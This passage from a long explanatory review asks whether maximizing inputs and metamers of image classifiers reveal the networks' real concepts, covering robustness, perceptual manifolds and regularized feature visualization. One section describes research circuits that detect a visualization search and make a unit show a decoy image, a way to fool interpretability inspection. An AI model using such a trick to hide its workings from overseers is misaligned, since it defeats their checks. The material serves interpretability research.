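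The formula is less trustworthy at such extremes because it assumes that features add up. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports clear exceptions in language models. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it to the activations. Activations far larger than any natural picture produces might therefore have effects that the overlaps don't predict.

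With that caution, superposition mainly supports the version of the artifact reading in which the network's geometry is the cause. Each feature in the maximizing input can be real and useful on photographs, but no photograph contains them all. A judge who learned that the score came from faint traces of wheels, grass and windows would have no reason to call the picture a cat. Superposition also gives the alien-concept reading some support, to the extent that "cat" overlaps with features that cats really share. It gives the wrong-concept reading less, because the "cat" score in this example is accurate to within about 0.16 on ordinary pictures and becomes badly wrong only when someone searches for inputs that make it so.

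## From small perturbations to full maximization: how many inputs a learned concept accepts

The permuted-label experiment allowed only small changes to each picture, so it tested non-robust features at roughly the strengths they have in ordinary photographs. The search for a maximizing input has no such limit and can push the same features far beyond anything in the data. Nobody has labelled pictures with features that strong, so we don't know whether the features still predict the class at those strengths.

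A good feature can mislead at extreme values, as with Tsipras and colleagues' 2,500 weak pixels. The average of the pixels is about 0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If a search sets every pixel to 1, the average is 47.5 standard deviations above the first class's usual value and 52.5 above the second's. The first class fits better, and the standard calculation gives odds of about $e^{250}$ to 1 in its favour. But a picture this far from both classes almost certainly belongs to neither, and a classifier with a fixed list of labels can't give that answer.

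Real networks are more complicated than a sum of pixels, so we have to find out by experiment which unnatural pictures they classify with high confidence, and how many there are.

### The set of inputs a network is confident about

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure this. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all pictures that the network assigns to $c$ with a confidence above some threshold $p_0$:

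$$\text{PM}_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>p_0\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of pixel values, and $p_0$ is normally 0.9. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident about CIFAR-10 photographs, so most photographs of cats are in the "cat" set. Robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident about the photographs they classify correctly, so their sets leave out many ordinary photographs.

Nobody can list every picture in such a set, so Salvatore and colleagues sampled it by running their search from noise up to a million times per class. They then measured how widely the results were spread, using the participation ratio:

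$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along one of $D$ perpendicular directions, and the ratio roughly counts the directions in which the samples vary a lot. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. Directions with little variance add little to the ratio, so variances of 1, 1 and 0.1 give about 2.2.

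| Network | Pixel values | Ratio for photographs of one class | Ratio for confident inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

A second measure, which compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the standard CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs.

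CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions, so it has no fixed list of classes. It turns a picture and a text into two lists of numbers, and the cosine similarity between them measures how well the picture and text match. Salvatore and colleagues searched for pictures with a similarity of at least 0.6 to prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom", and the results looked like noise. They looked the same when the prompt was a string of meaningless letters, and the set of pictures had about the same dimension.

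Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. Salvatore and colleagues therefore describe networks as exponentially misaligned with people, meaning that a network confidently calls exponentially many pictures cats when a person would not. They think this misalignment also causes adversarial examples. If the "cat" set reaches almost everywhere, every picture of a dog has a "cat" input close by.

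They worked out the distance for a simplified case, in which the perceptual manifold is a solid ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions at a random place in the space of possible pictures. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}}-R_{\text{eff}}\right\}^2$$

Two random pictures differ by 1/6 per pixel value on average, after squaring. The first term adds up this difference over the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The second term covers the other directions, where the ellipsoid's typical radius $R_{\text{eff}}$ makes up some or all of the distance. A ten-dimensional ellipsoid at CIFAR-10's size is about 510 away, hardly closer than another random picture would be (512). In simulations with radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid grew to the full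 3,072 dimensions. (The formula gives about 11 at that point, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.)

Real networks showed a similar pattern. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those that resisted attacks better tended to have lower-dimensional manifolds, and those manifolds were further from where the search started. The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and fell towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones.

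Low dimension also went with pictures that Salvatore and colleagues judged recognizable by eye. The network with 71% accuracy under attack produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 60% accuracy under attack produced recognizable dogs and horses, with ratios of 307 and 289. In a network with 43% accuracy under attack, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, and the pictures for every class looked like noise.

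### How much of the dimension comes from the search

The ellipsoid formula also shows that a set's size affects how close it is at least as much as its dimension does. An ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions but a radius of 1 is still about 468 away. A set can have full dimension while filling almost none of the space. This must be true of most of these sets, because all ten classes of the standard network have nearly full dimension, yet the network cannot assign any picture to two classes with over 90% confidence in each.

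The sampling method is a bigger problem. Every search began with independent random pixels, which vary equally in every direction. If the network is confident about some picture very close to each starting point, the search stops there, and the samples will be almost as varied as the starting noise, whatever the shape of the set they came from.

We can check this by asking what pure noise would score. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, give an approximate formula for the participation ratio of a limited sample:

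$$\frac{1}{d_{\text{sample}}}\approx\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

$P$ is the number of samples, $Q$ is the number of pixel values in each, and $\gamma$ is the dimension we would find with unlimited samples and values. For pure noise $\gamma$ is infinite, since every extra pixel would add another independent direction. A million pictures of pure noise would therefore score about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and about 130,800 at ImageNet's. The standard networks scored about 3,060 and over 130,000, almost exactly what we would expect without the search. CLIP's score is within about 4% of the value for noise.

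Other measurements support this. The standard network's samples had a variance of about 0.1 in nearly every direction, close to the 0.083 of uniform random pixels. They also had the flat frequency spectrum of white noise, whereas in photographs much more of the variation is in large, smooth shapes.

A search that started from photographs would probably give a much lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues ran such searches to measure distance, and found that they reached the manifold over slightly shorter distances than searches from noise, but did not use the samples to estimate dimension. If a photograph of a dog needs only a tiny change to enter the "truck" set, the result is still nearly the same photograph. A collection of such pictures should therefore vary about as much as ordinary photographs do, so its participation ratio should be in the tens, not the thousands.

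CLIP's search went much further from ordinary data. Photographs typically have a similarity of only about 0.3 to a simple prompt, and white noise has about 0.25. The threshold of 0.6 is therefore seven times as far above noise as photographs are, and it excludes practically every real photograph of a bedroom. CLIP's samples are thus a good example of features at untested strengths, but weak evidence of what CLIP ordinarily matches with "bedroom". The meaningless prompt supports this second conclusion, since a dimension that is equally high for "bedroom" and for random letters is weak evidence about CLIP's concept of a bedroom.

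The comparison with photographs also slightly understates the range of images people accept as cats, because people recognize cats in drawings and through heavy noise, but this effect is too small to close the gap. Suppose photographs of cats have a total variance of 180 and a participation ratio of 10. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, a fifth of the full range, to every pixel value would raise the ratio only to about 28.

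### Evidence that does not start from noise

There is better evidence that these sets are large. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from a training photograph of a different class and changed it only along $d$ random directions, searching for an image that the network would confidently assign to the target class. In three-dimensional space, a line and a plane usually meet, because their dimensions add up to three, but two lines usually miss each other. By the same reasoning, if the search needs $d^*$ random directions to reach 50% confidence in a class, the effective dimension of that class's set is about $D-d^*$, where $D$ is the dimension of the input space.

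For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the estimated dimension was above 3,000 for all ten classes. So the search needed fewer than 72 random directions to turn a photograph into an input that the network classified as any other class. This estimate also depends on the set's size, because a large set close to the photograph is easier to hit than a small, distant one. But a noisy starting point can't explain the high values.

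Fort and colleagues also found that better networks usually had higher-dimensional sets. The dimension was higher for networks trained on more photographs and for networks that coped better with blur, noise and similar corruption. It was lower for networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which had learned nothing useful about the classes. Salvatore and colleagues found the opposite trend for resistance to attacks. The two papers measured different kinds of robustness with different methods, so both trends could be right. Even so, we can't treat a high dimension as a sign that a network has learned a bad concept.

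The one exception was averaging the probabilities from several separately trained networks, which improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. For small groups, the number of missing dimensions $d^*$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks. Fort and colleagues suggest that each network's confident regions extend in fairly random directions, so an image that one network confidently classifies as a cat often won't get the same confident label from the others.

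The main finding from the 2026 results that still holds is that a standard network has a confident "cat" input very close to almost any picture, whether a photograph or static. The low dimensions of the robust networks are also informative, since those searches started from the same noise. To reach a ratio of 250, the search must have replaced most of the noise with something the samples share. The true sets could still be larger, because gradient ascent may lead many starting points to similar pictures. For some robust networks, Salvatore and colleagues also had to add noise or momentum to make the search succeed.

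Much of the static in a standard network's samples was already in the starting image, and the part that the search added may be no stronger than an ordinary adversarial perturbation. In these samples the network's features appear in an unusual setting, whereas CLIP's samples activate them at abnormal strengths. To separate the two problems, we need inputs that look strange but activate the features at ordinary strengths.

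### Static with the activations of a photograph

Vision scientists use the word "metamers" for two stimuli that are physically different but look identical to people. For example, two different mixtures of wavelengths can appear as exactly the same colour. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for neural networks. They recorded a layer's activations $a$ for a photograph, then started from white noise and adjusted its pixels until the new activations $a'$ were nearly the same, by minimizing

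$$\frac{\|a'-a\|}{\|a\|}$$

Once one layer matches, all later layers match too, so the network gives the photograph and its metamer the same label. Each feature in the matched layer has nearly the value that a real photograph gave it, so none has an unusual strength. A search counted as successful only if the match was far closer than for random pairs of photographs and the network's label stayed the same.

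Feather and colleagues asked volunteers to sort metamers from ten standard vision networks into 16 categories. People did well on metamers from early layers, which look much like the original photograph. Accuracy fell steadily for later layers, to near chance (one in sixteen) for the last ones. Most of these late metamers look like noise. The wrong answers had no reliable pattern, so people don't seem to have picked up faint hints of the right category.

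The same thing happened with networks that had learned without labels, and with two networks for recognizing spoken words, whose late metamers sounded like noise. An input can therefore look or sound like nonsense without producing extreme feature strengths, since a network can treat static like a photograph while all its late features have normal values.

Some freedom of this kind is unavoidable. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), Xu, Jiang and colleagues count the free directions for graph neural networks, and the same calculation works for pictures. If an input has $d$ numbers and small changes to it can move the activations in only $r$ independent directions, the input can change in $d-r$ directions without affecting the activations. A ResNet-50 turns 150,528 pixel values into 2,048 numbers before its final layer, so at least 148,480 directions are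 free around any picture. A perfect cat detector with a single output would have even more. Movement in the free directions matters if it changes what a person sees, and for standard networks it clearly does.

People must have free directions too, but researchers can't compute them without access to the activations in someone's brain. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, found a partial solution. They altered a photograph along a few directions taken from a network, using each volunteer's answers to adjust the next picture, to measure how large a change had to be before people noticed it. People were less sensitive to changes in the network's early features than in its late ones. The method covers only a handful of directions, but it measures human perception directly, without needing a network that shares it.

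### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training made late metamers much easier to recognize, though still harder than photographs. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. The improvement from adversarial training fits with the recognizable samples that Salvatore and colleagues got from robust networks.

However, more robust networks did not reliably have more recognizable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained vision networks, the correlation between robustness and recognizability was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were equally hard to attack. One had filters that remove very fine detail before the network shrinks its internal image, and its metamers were far more recognizable than the other's.

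A robust network keeps calling a picture a cat after changes that people can't see, so it accepts more of the pictures that people accept, but it could still accept plenty of static too. Its metamers are recognizable only if it also rejects the inputs that people would reject. Researchers who want a concept to be safe to maximize would have to test for this separately, since a high score against small attacks doesn't guarantee it.

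### Metamers for several networks at once

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to other networks, which mostly failed to recognize those from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across networks and layers, the metamers that other networks recognized were largely the ones that people recognized. Feather and colleagues concluded that each network has blind spots that neither people nor other networks share, and that adversarial training removes some of them.

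If so, matching several networks together should give more natural results, because a change that one network ignores will usually affect another. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their search cycled through the networks, taking ten steps to match each one, for 40,000 steps in total. With four standard convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across the whole picture), the metamers remained recognizable even when they matched layers 80% of the way through each network.

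The researchers judged whether the metamers were recognizable by inspecting them and by testing them on about 25 other networks, but they did not test volunteers. On average, those networks labeled late metamers correctly 41.9% of the time, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. The only convolutional network in the comparison was also not one of the four in the group, so some of the improvement could come from the choice of networks.

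The approach did not work for standard vision transformers, which compare all the patches of a picture with one another. Metamers made for four of them were neither natural nor recognizable. Matching four networks fixes more numbers than matching one, and so leaves fewer directions free, whether the networks are transformers or convolutional. The failure with transformers therefore counts against this as a simple explanation of the success with convolutional networks. Perhaps transformers are more likely to ignore the same changes to a picture, in which case adding another transformer would do little to rule those changes out.

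Metamers from adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other networks often failed to recognize them. So networks aren't always a good substitute for human judges, despite the close agreement that Feather and colleagues had found.

A larger follow-up suggests related networks do share blind spots. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) fitted 80 image classifiers from 15 design families to predict brain activity in two visual areas of eight people. They then made 9,000 metamers, each matching a photograph in the predictions of every network in one family. On their scale, 0 means a network predicts the same brain response to the metamer as to the original photograph, and −1 means its predictions differ as much as they do for two unrelated photographs.

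The average score was −0.087 for networks in the family that the metamer was made for, and −0.413 for networks in other families. A gap in this direction was inevitable because the search had optimized only the first score. But it shows that optimizing a metamer for up to 15 related networks at once doesn't guarantee that it will work on networks of a different design. Metamers made for the VGG family worked fairly well on other families, while other families' metamers worked less well on VGG. Ono and colleagues did not test whether people could recognize the pictures, and they warn that searches from noise may mostly reveal how networks behave on inputs unlike their training data.

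These results favour the artifact reading for static made with a single network. If the static expressed a concept that networks share and people can't see, other networks should recognize it, and mostly they don't. This evidence is limited, though, because a metamer can contain a shared pattern along with a lot of leftover noise. The noise doesn't affect the first network's response, but it may keep a second network from responding to the pattern.

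An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that this does happen. Their non-robust training set was, in effect, a collection of late metamers, and even the version built from noise taught a new network to classify ordinary photographs far better than chance. A network trained on such pictures can learn which parts go with the label and which to ignore, but a network tested on them without that training cannot. An image that looks like static to people and that only one network recognizes can therefore contain real information about the class.

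## How the search method shapes the maximizing input

When Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that maximize CLIP's score for "a photo of a bedroom" by adjusting every pixel separately, the results looked like noise. Other researchers have obtained recognizable volcanoes and winter scenes from CLIP models by changing only how the search alters the picture, while keeping the weights fixed. If the same network can produce both kinds of image, how a maximizing input looks must depend partly on the search, as the artifact reading predicts.

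### Three ways to steer the gradient

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, traced the static partly to how networks are built. Many layers move their filters across the picture more than one pixel at a time. A filter three pixels wide that moves in steps of two covers every second pixel twice and the others once. The gradient therefore tends to be larger at some pixels than at their neighbours, whatever the picture shows, and gradient ascent adds this checkerboard pattern at every step. Long searches usually also bring out some of what a neuron detects, but the fine patterns dominate, and Olah and colleagues did not think they fully understood why.

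One remedy is a smoothness penalty, which lowers a picture's total whenever neighbouring pixels differ:

$$S_c(x)-\lambda\sum_{i,j\ \text{neighbours}}(x_i-x_j)^2$$

The gradient of this total pushes each pixel towards its neighbours' values as well as towards values that raise the score. Along a row of pixels, a pattern that alternates at every pixel incurs about 100 times the penalty of an equally strong wave that repeats every 32 pixels, so it remains only if it raises the score far more. Blurring the picture after each step has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken real edges, because these are sharp changes too.

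With random shifts, the program instead moves the picture a little before each step and computes the gradient for the moved version, so over many steps the search follows an average of these gradients. Moving an alternating pattern by one pixel turns its light pixels dark and its dark pixels light, so its contributions to the average tend to cancel, while a broad shape hardly changes. Olah and colleagues shifted their pictures by up to 16 pixels, rotated them by up to five degrees and rescaled them by up to 5%.

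The third method describes the picture as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and adjusts the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels. In photographs, a wave's typical strength falls roughly in proportion to $1/f$, where $f$ is the number of cycles across the picture. The search therefore writes the strength of wave $k$ as $s_k z_k$, with $s_k = 1/f_k$, and adjusts $z_k$. If $g_k$ is the gradient for the wave itself, the gradient for $z_k$ is $s_k g_k$. A step of size $\alpha$ then changes the wave's strength by

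$$\alpha\, s_k^2\, g_k$$

With equal gradients, a wave with 16 cycles changes 256 times more slowly than a wave with one.

A smoothness penalty changes which picture scores highest. Searching in frequency space leaves every picture's score the same and changes only the path the search takes. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether this path only led to the same picture faster. Their pictures kept improving with exponentially more steps, which suggests the search had not finished. A recognizable picture found this way scores highly on the unmodified network, but pictures that look like static may score higher.

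Later methods control the frequencies more tightly. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) fixes the strength of every frequency in advance, so the search adjusts only how the waves line up. The method produced visualizations for large modern networks without a separate model of what images look like.

### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, built each picture from layers at many resolutions, from a single pixel up to the full 224 × 224. Their program enlarges every layer to full size, adds the layers together and uses a squashing function, tanh, to keep the result within the legal range:

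$$I=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{224}\text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

Here $P_r$ is the layer with $r \times r$ pixels, and the search adjusts all the layers together. The finest layer can produce any picture by itself, including static, but the coarse layers make broad changes much faster. One pixel in the 7 × 7 layer covers 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels of the final picture, and its gradient is the sum of theirs. If those 1,024 gradients are equal, the sum is 1,024 times as large as one of them, but if their signs are random, it is typically only 32 times as large.

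Fort and Whitaker searched for pictures that matched a text prompt according to three CLIP models, whose gradients they averaged. At each of 100 steps, they used 32 copies of the picture, each shifted by up to 56 pixels and with added noise. The search took seconds on one graphics processor. For "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", four separate runs gave four different but recognizable eruptions. The method also produced recognizable but far from perfect flags. In another test, the target was the 512 numbers that CLIP computes from the 150,528 pixel values of an existing picture. The search recovered the picture's main objects, colours and layout.

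They also added the parts of the method one at a time. Adjusting the pixels directly produced pictures that looked like noise. Adding the shifts, the noise and the extra CLIP models gave some structure but no coherent scene, and then adding the layers gave natural-looking pictures. Those pictures required both the layers and the combination of shifts and noise, but a single CLIP model was enough. They judged the pictures by eye, and quality varied between runs and prompts. Some CLIP models gave particularly bad pictures for no obvious reason.

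Fort and Whitaker concluded that networks trained only to recognize or match pictures already contain much of the knowledge needed to make them. As one sign of success, they pointed out that their pictures have the frequency spectrum of photographs, in which power (strength squared) falls roughly as $1/f^2$. But the layers could produce this spectrum without any help from CLIP. A wave with $f$ cycles fits only in layers with at least about $2f$ pixels per side, and one step in layer $r$ changes the wave by about $(224/r)^2$ times its gradient. Adding up the layers gives

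$$\sum_{r=2f}^{224}\left(\frac{224}{r}\right)^2\approx 224^2\left(\frac{1}{2f}-\frac{1}{224}\right)$$

At low frequencies this is nearly proportional to $1/f$, so the power is nearly proportional to $1/f^2$. Even if the gradient were white noise, with equal strength at every frequency, the image would have roughly the spectrum of a photograph.

The eruption is better evidence, because the layers contain no information about volcanoes. When the prompt changes and the rest of the search stays the same, the scene changes, so the content must come from CLIP. CLIP's scores can guide a search from a blank start to something people recognize. This undermines the simplest form of the wrong-concept reading, in which CLIP has learned only a statistical pattern that happens to match photographs of volcanoes.

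However, the result does not show that CLIP would give static a low score. Fort and Whitaker accept that both natural pictures and noise-like patterns can match the same description, and their method leads to the natural ones. They also had to steer the search away from some matches that people wouldn't want. They gave the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight because the search could otherwise get a high score by spelling out the prompt in the picture. Other added phrases discouraged overlapping images or encouraged dramatic lighting. The pictures therefore partly reflect the researchers' judgment about what a good match looks like.

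### A search without gradients

A search that never uses the gradient would avoid the problem if the gradient's checkerboards were its only cause. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) uses one such search. An image generator already trained on natural images turns lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures. An evolutionary algorithm tries 50 lists at a time and uses the best 30% to choose the next 50. It looks for pictures that get nearly the same class score from the network as a reference photograph, but whose activations in an earlier layer are as different from the photograph's as possible.

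They compared the results with metamers, which are images made by gradient descent to match the activations of the same photographs. Twelve other networks, half of them adversarially trained, sorted the pictures into 12 categories. Random guessing would score 8.3%. The table gives the networks' accuracy on pictures made using a late layer of a ResNet-50.

| Network searched | Method | Standard judges | Adversarially trained judges |
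|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Metamers, with gradients | 31.0% | 12.1% |
| Standard | Evolution, without gradients | 77.9% | 63.6% |
| Adversarially trained | Metamers, with gradients | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Adversarially trained | Evolution, without gradients | 72.1% | 88.8% |

For the standard network, the gradient-free pictures were much easier to recognize, but the two methods differ in more than their use of gradients. A metamer must match every activation in the layer, while the evolved picture need only preserve one class score. The generator also makes static hard to produce. Tausani and colleagues noticed that their pictures lacked the fine patterns usual for standard networks, and suggested the generator was biasing the search towards natural images.

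The generator still did not make every picture recognizable. When the search optimized for the largest change in the standard network's input pixels instead of its late activations, standard judges recognized only 39.7% of the pictures and adversarially trained judges 22.4%. A standard network can therefore give a high class score to hard-to-recognize pictures even when they come from a generator trained on natural images, and gradient artifacts can't explain this.

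Twenty-five volunteers also tried to identify pictures shown for a twentieth of a second. Some were maximizing inputs from an earlier gradient-free method that also uses an image generator. People recognized the adversarially trained network's maximizing inputs about as well as ordinary photographs, but did much worse with the standard network's. The search was the same for both, so the difference must come from the networks.

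### Changing the network instead of the search

Adversarially trained networks don't need any of these aids. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used gradient ascent, with no smoothness penalty, shifts or special coordinates, to maximize single activations in the penultimate layers of two ResNet-50s, one standard and one adversarially trained. The standard network's results looked meaningless and often resembled the starting picture. In the adversarially trained network, each activation produced a recognizable pattern, such as stripes, and the same pattern appeared whether the search started from noise or from a photograph.

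They also compared the maximizing inputs with the test photographs that activated the same unit most strongly, and found the same visual patterns in both. This comparison links the search result to the network's behaviour on ordinary pictures, which the look of a maximizing input can't do by itself. Surprisingly, adversarial training affected searches that started from pure noise and ended far from any training picture, even though it covers only small changes to photographs.

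In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues raised whole class scores in the same way and obtained realistic pictures for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The classifier labeled only 45% of ordinary test pictures correctly, so a network doesn't need to be very accurate to produce recognizable pictures.

Their starting points were less neutral, however. They measured the average of a class's photographs and how the pixels varied together, then drew random starting pictures with the same statistics, so the search began with some of the class's typical colours and layout.

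The quality scores for Santurkar and colleagues' pictures also show why another network can be unreliable for measuring image quality. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier recognizes the pictures with high confidence and they cover many classes. On ImageNet, their pictures scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and lower values are better. On this measure, their pictures scored 36.0, worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explained the conflict by the fact that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between networks and could make the separate classifier overconfident.

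Later researchers found that milder adversarial training also works. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) used single-step attacks instead of seven-step ones, and the patterns remained recognizable but were slightly less complex. *MAGIC* (2022) generated pictures with a classifier that was trained against only very small changes and kept most of its ordinary accuracy. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), a robust classifier also guided a diffusion model to better pictures than a standard classifier did. There is less agreement on why adversarial training has these effects. *MAGIC* describes one proposal that it teaches more high-level features, and another that it keeps the gradient closer to the directions in which natural images vary.

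Engstrom and Tsipras's team kept the search fixed and changed the weights, and the maximizing inputs changed from static to recognizable patterns. The search therefore can't be the only cause of the static, so these results count against the artifact reading, although they are sometimes taken as support for it. The recognizable patterns also don't show that the standard network's concept is sound, because they come from a different network whose training discourages fragile features.

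### Does the prior supply the naturalness?

The regularized searches all impose a visual prior, such as a smoothness preference or an image generator. If the prior can make almost anything look natural, a recognizable maximizing input may reflect the prior rather than the network. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues raised this objection to earlier visualization methods, and Olah and colleagues had already warned that with a learned prior, it can be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network.

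Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, showed how much a prior can do without having learned anything. They took an image-generating network $f_\theta$ with random weights and gave it a fixed input of random noise, $z$. They then adjusted the weights to reproduce a single target picture $x_0$:

$$\min_\theta\|f_\theta(z)-x_0\|^2$$

With enough steps, such a network can reproduce almost any picture, but it reproduced a photograph much faster than white noise or the same photograph with its pixels shuffled. Stopping early therefore gives a natural-looking picture. Chakrabarty and Maji's *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* (2019) found that the network fits low frequencies first, so early stopping removes fine detail much as blurring does. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) found the same preference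 for photographs over noise in a simpler network and explained it mathematically from the network's structure.

Ulyanov and colleagues then used the untrained generator to search for pictures that produce the same activations in AlexNet as a given photograph. For late layers, the resulting pictures were often recognizable, while those found with a smoothness penalty instead were still noisy. The structure of an untrained generator can supply clean edges and coherent textures, so their presence is not evidence that a classifier has learned what photographs look like.

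An untrained generator has not been trained on images of dogs, so if a dog appears in its output, AlexNet's activations must have specified it. The same reasoning applies to the volcanoes from CLIP. It applies less well when the generator was trained on natural images, because that generator can already produce animals, and a vague signal from the classifier might be enough to select one.

The opposite danger is that the search produces a clear object that has nothing to do with how the network treats photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks that behave this way. They began with two units in a trained classifier, $F$, which responds to feathers, and $D$, which responds to donuts. They added a detector $E$ that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the pictures that arise during a visualization search, then combined them into a new unit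 $A$:

$$A=\text{ReLU}(D-kE)+\text{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $k$ is a very large number. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the first term vanishes and $A$ equals $F$. During a search, $E = 0$, so the second term vanishes and $A$ equals $D$. The unit therefore detects feathers in photographs, but its maximizing input shows a donut.

The detector can easily tell the search's images from photographs because the search starts from noise and its images never look quite like photographs. It was right 99.49% of the time. When Geirhos and colleagues used this circuit to change the visualizations of every unit in the classifier's last layer, the classifier's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa.

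A second method, which needed no detector, added units to one layer of a ResNet-50. These units stay inactive on photographs and switch on only when activations become much stronger than any photograph makes them, as usually happens during a visualization search. All 512 units in the layer then gave nearly identical pictures, while the network's accuracy did not change.

An ordinary classifier has no such circuit, but it might still process maximizing inputs differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an unmodified network, using visualizations made with the methods of Olah and colleagues. At each layer, they compared the activations for a class's visualization with those for photographs of the class. On their scale, 1 means the activations are as similar as those for two photographs of the same class, and 0 means they are no more similar than those for photographs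 of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

This low similarity is good evidence that even regularized visualizations are poor guides to how the network processes photographs step by step, but weaker evidence about the concept it arrives at. The network might also process a pencil drawing of a cat differently from photographs in most layers, because the drawing has unusual colours and textures, and we would still call it a picture of a cat. To judge how much the low similarity counts against the visualizations, we would need the same measurement for drawings that the network classifies correctly.

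Geirhos and colleagues also proved that maximizing inputs can't be reliable in general. Suppose we know only where a function $f$ is highest and lowest, and its values at those two points. Whatever method $D$ we use to predict its other values, there is another function $f'$ with the same extremes for which

$$\|f'-D\|_\infty\ \ge\ \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The left side is the largest error on any input. Always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest values does just as well. The result holds for neural networks as a class, including trained ones, unless we know much more about the function. It is a worst-case result, so visualizations may still be informative about the networks that training usually produces. The theorem applies whether the maximizing input is a recognizable cat or static, so neither can establish for certain whether the network uses the right concept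 on photographs.

### A comparison that could separate the two explanations

A regularized search could reveal a concept that noise had obscured, or it could replace a strange concept with a familiar-looking one. Researchers could test which it does by applying the same search to networks whose concepts they already know.

The simplest control is to run the search on a network with random weights. If a search for "cat" still returned a cat, it would have to come from the prior. Fort and Whitaker do not report this control, but their layers would probably pass it, since they contain no information about cats. The volunteers saw a difference between standard and adversarially trained networks, which is also evidence that a learned prior doesn't hide everything about the network being searched.

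A harder test would use networks that have learned the wrong thing. Suppose every "cat" picture in a training set has a green border, and the network relies on the border to recognize cats. If the search shows what the network learned, the border should appear in the result. If the result is an ordinary cat, the prior is hiding the mistake. Santurkar and colleagues ran into a similar problem by accident with a robust classifier trained only to distinguish horses from zebras. The classifier seems to have relied on the background, and because the search had no image prior that could hide this, raising the "zebra" score did not turn a horse into a convincing zebra.

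A border or a background is easy to see, so most searches should find it. Non-robust features are harder to find, because smoothness penalties, random shifts and coarse layers all tend to suppress faint, fine patterns. Ilyas and colleagues' permuted-label network would make a good test case. All its training pictures labelled "deer" looked like cats, but it recognizes ordinary deer mainly by faint patterns.

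None of these studies ran a regularized search for "deer" in this network. If such a search returned a clear cat, it would have found the visible shape that went with the label and missed the patterns that matter more on photographs. A recognizable deer would be strong evidence for the search, since it would show that the method can turn faint patterns into something people can see.

Researchers should always check the result on photographs. Olah and colleagues give a small example of how this can correct a mistaken impression. The maximizing input for one neuron was easily recognizable as the top of a dog's head, with eyes. But when they searched for several different maximizing inputs at once, some had no eyes, while all had fur. The neuron also responded to a photograph of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

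## Features people cannot see and the standard for a correct concept

If the alien-concept reading is right, a maximizing input looks like static only because people can't see the patterns that a network has learned. Psychologists have tested this by showing volunteers adversarial examples and maximizing inputs. People pick up on some of the patterns, though far less than networks do. But whether or not people can see a pattern, it can predict "cat" very well without being what makes something a cat, so we also need a standard for when a concept is correct.

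### Guessing the network's label

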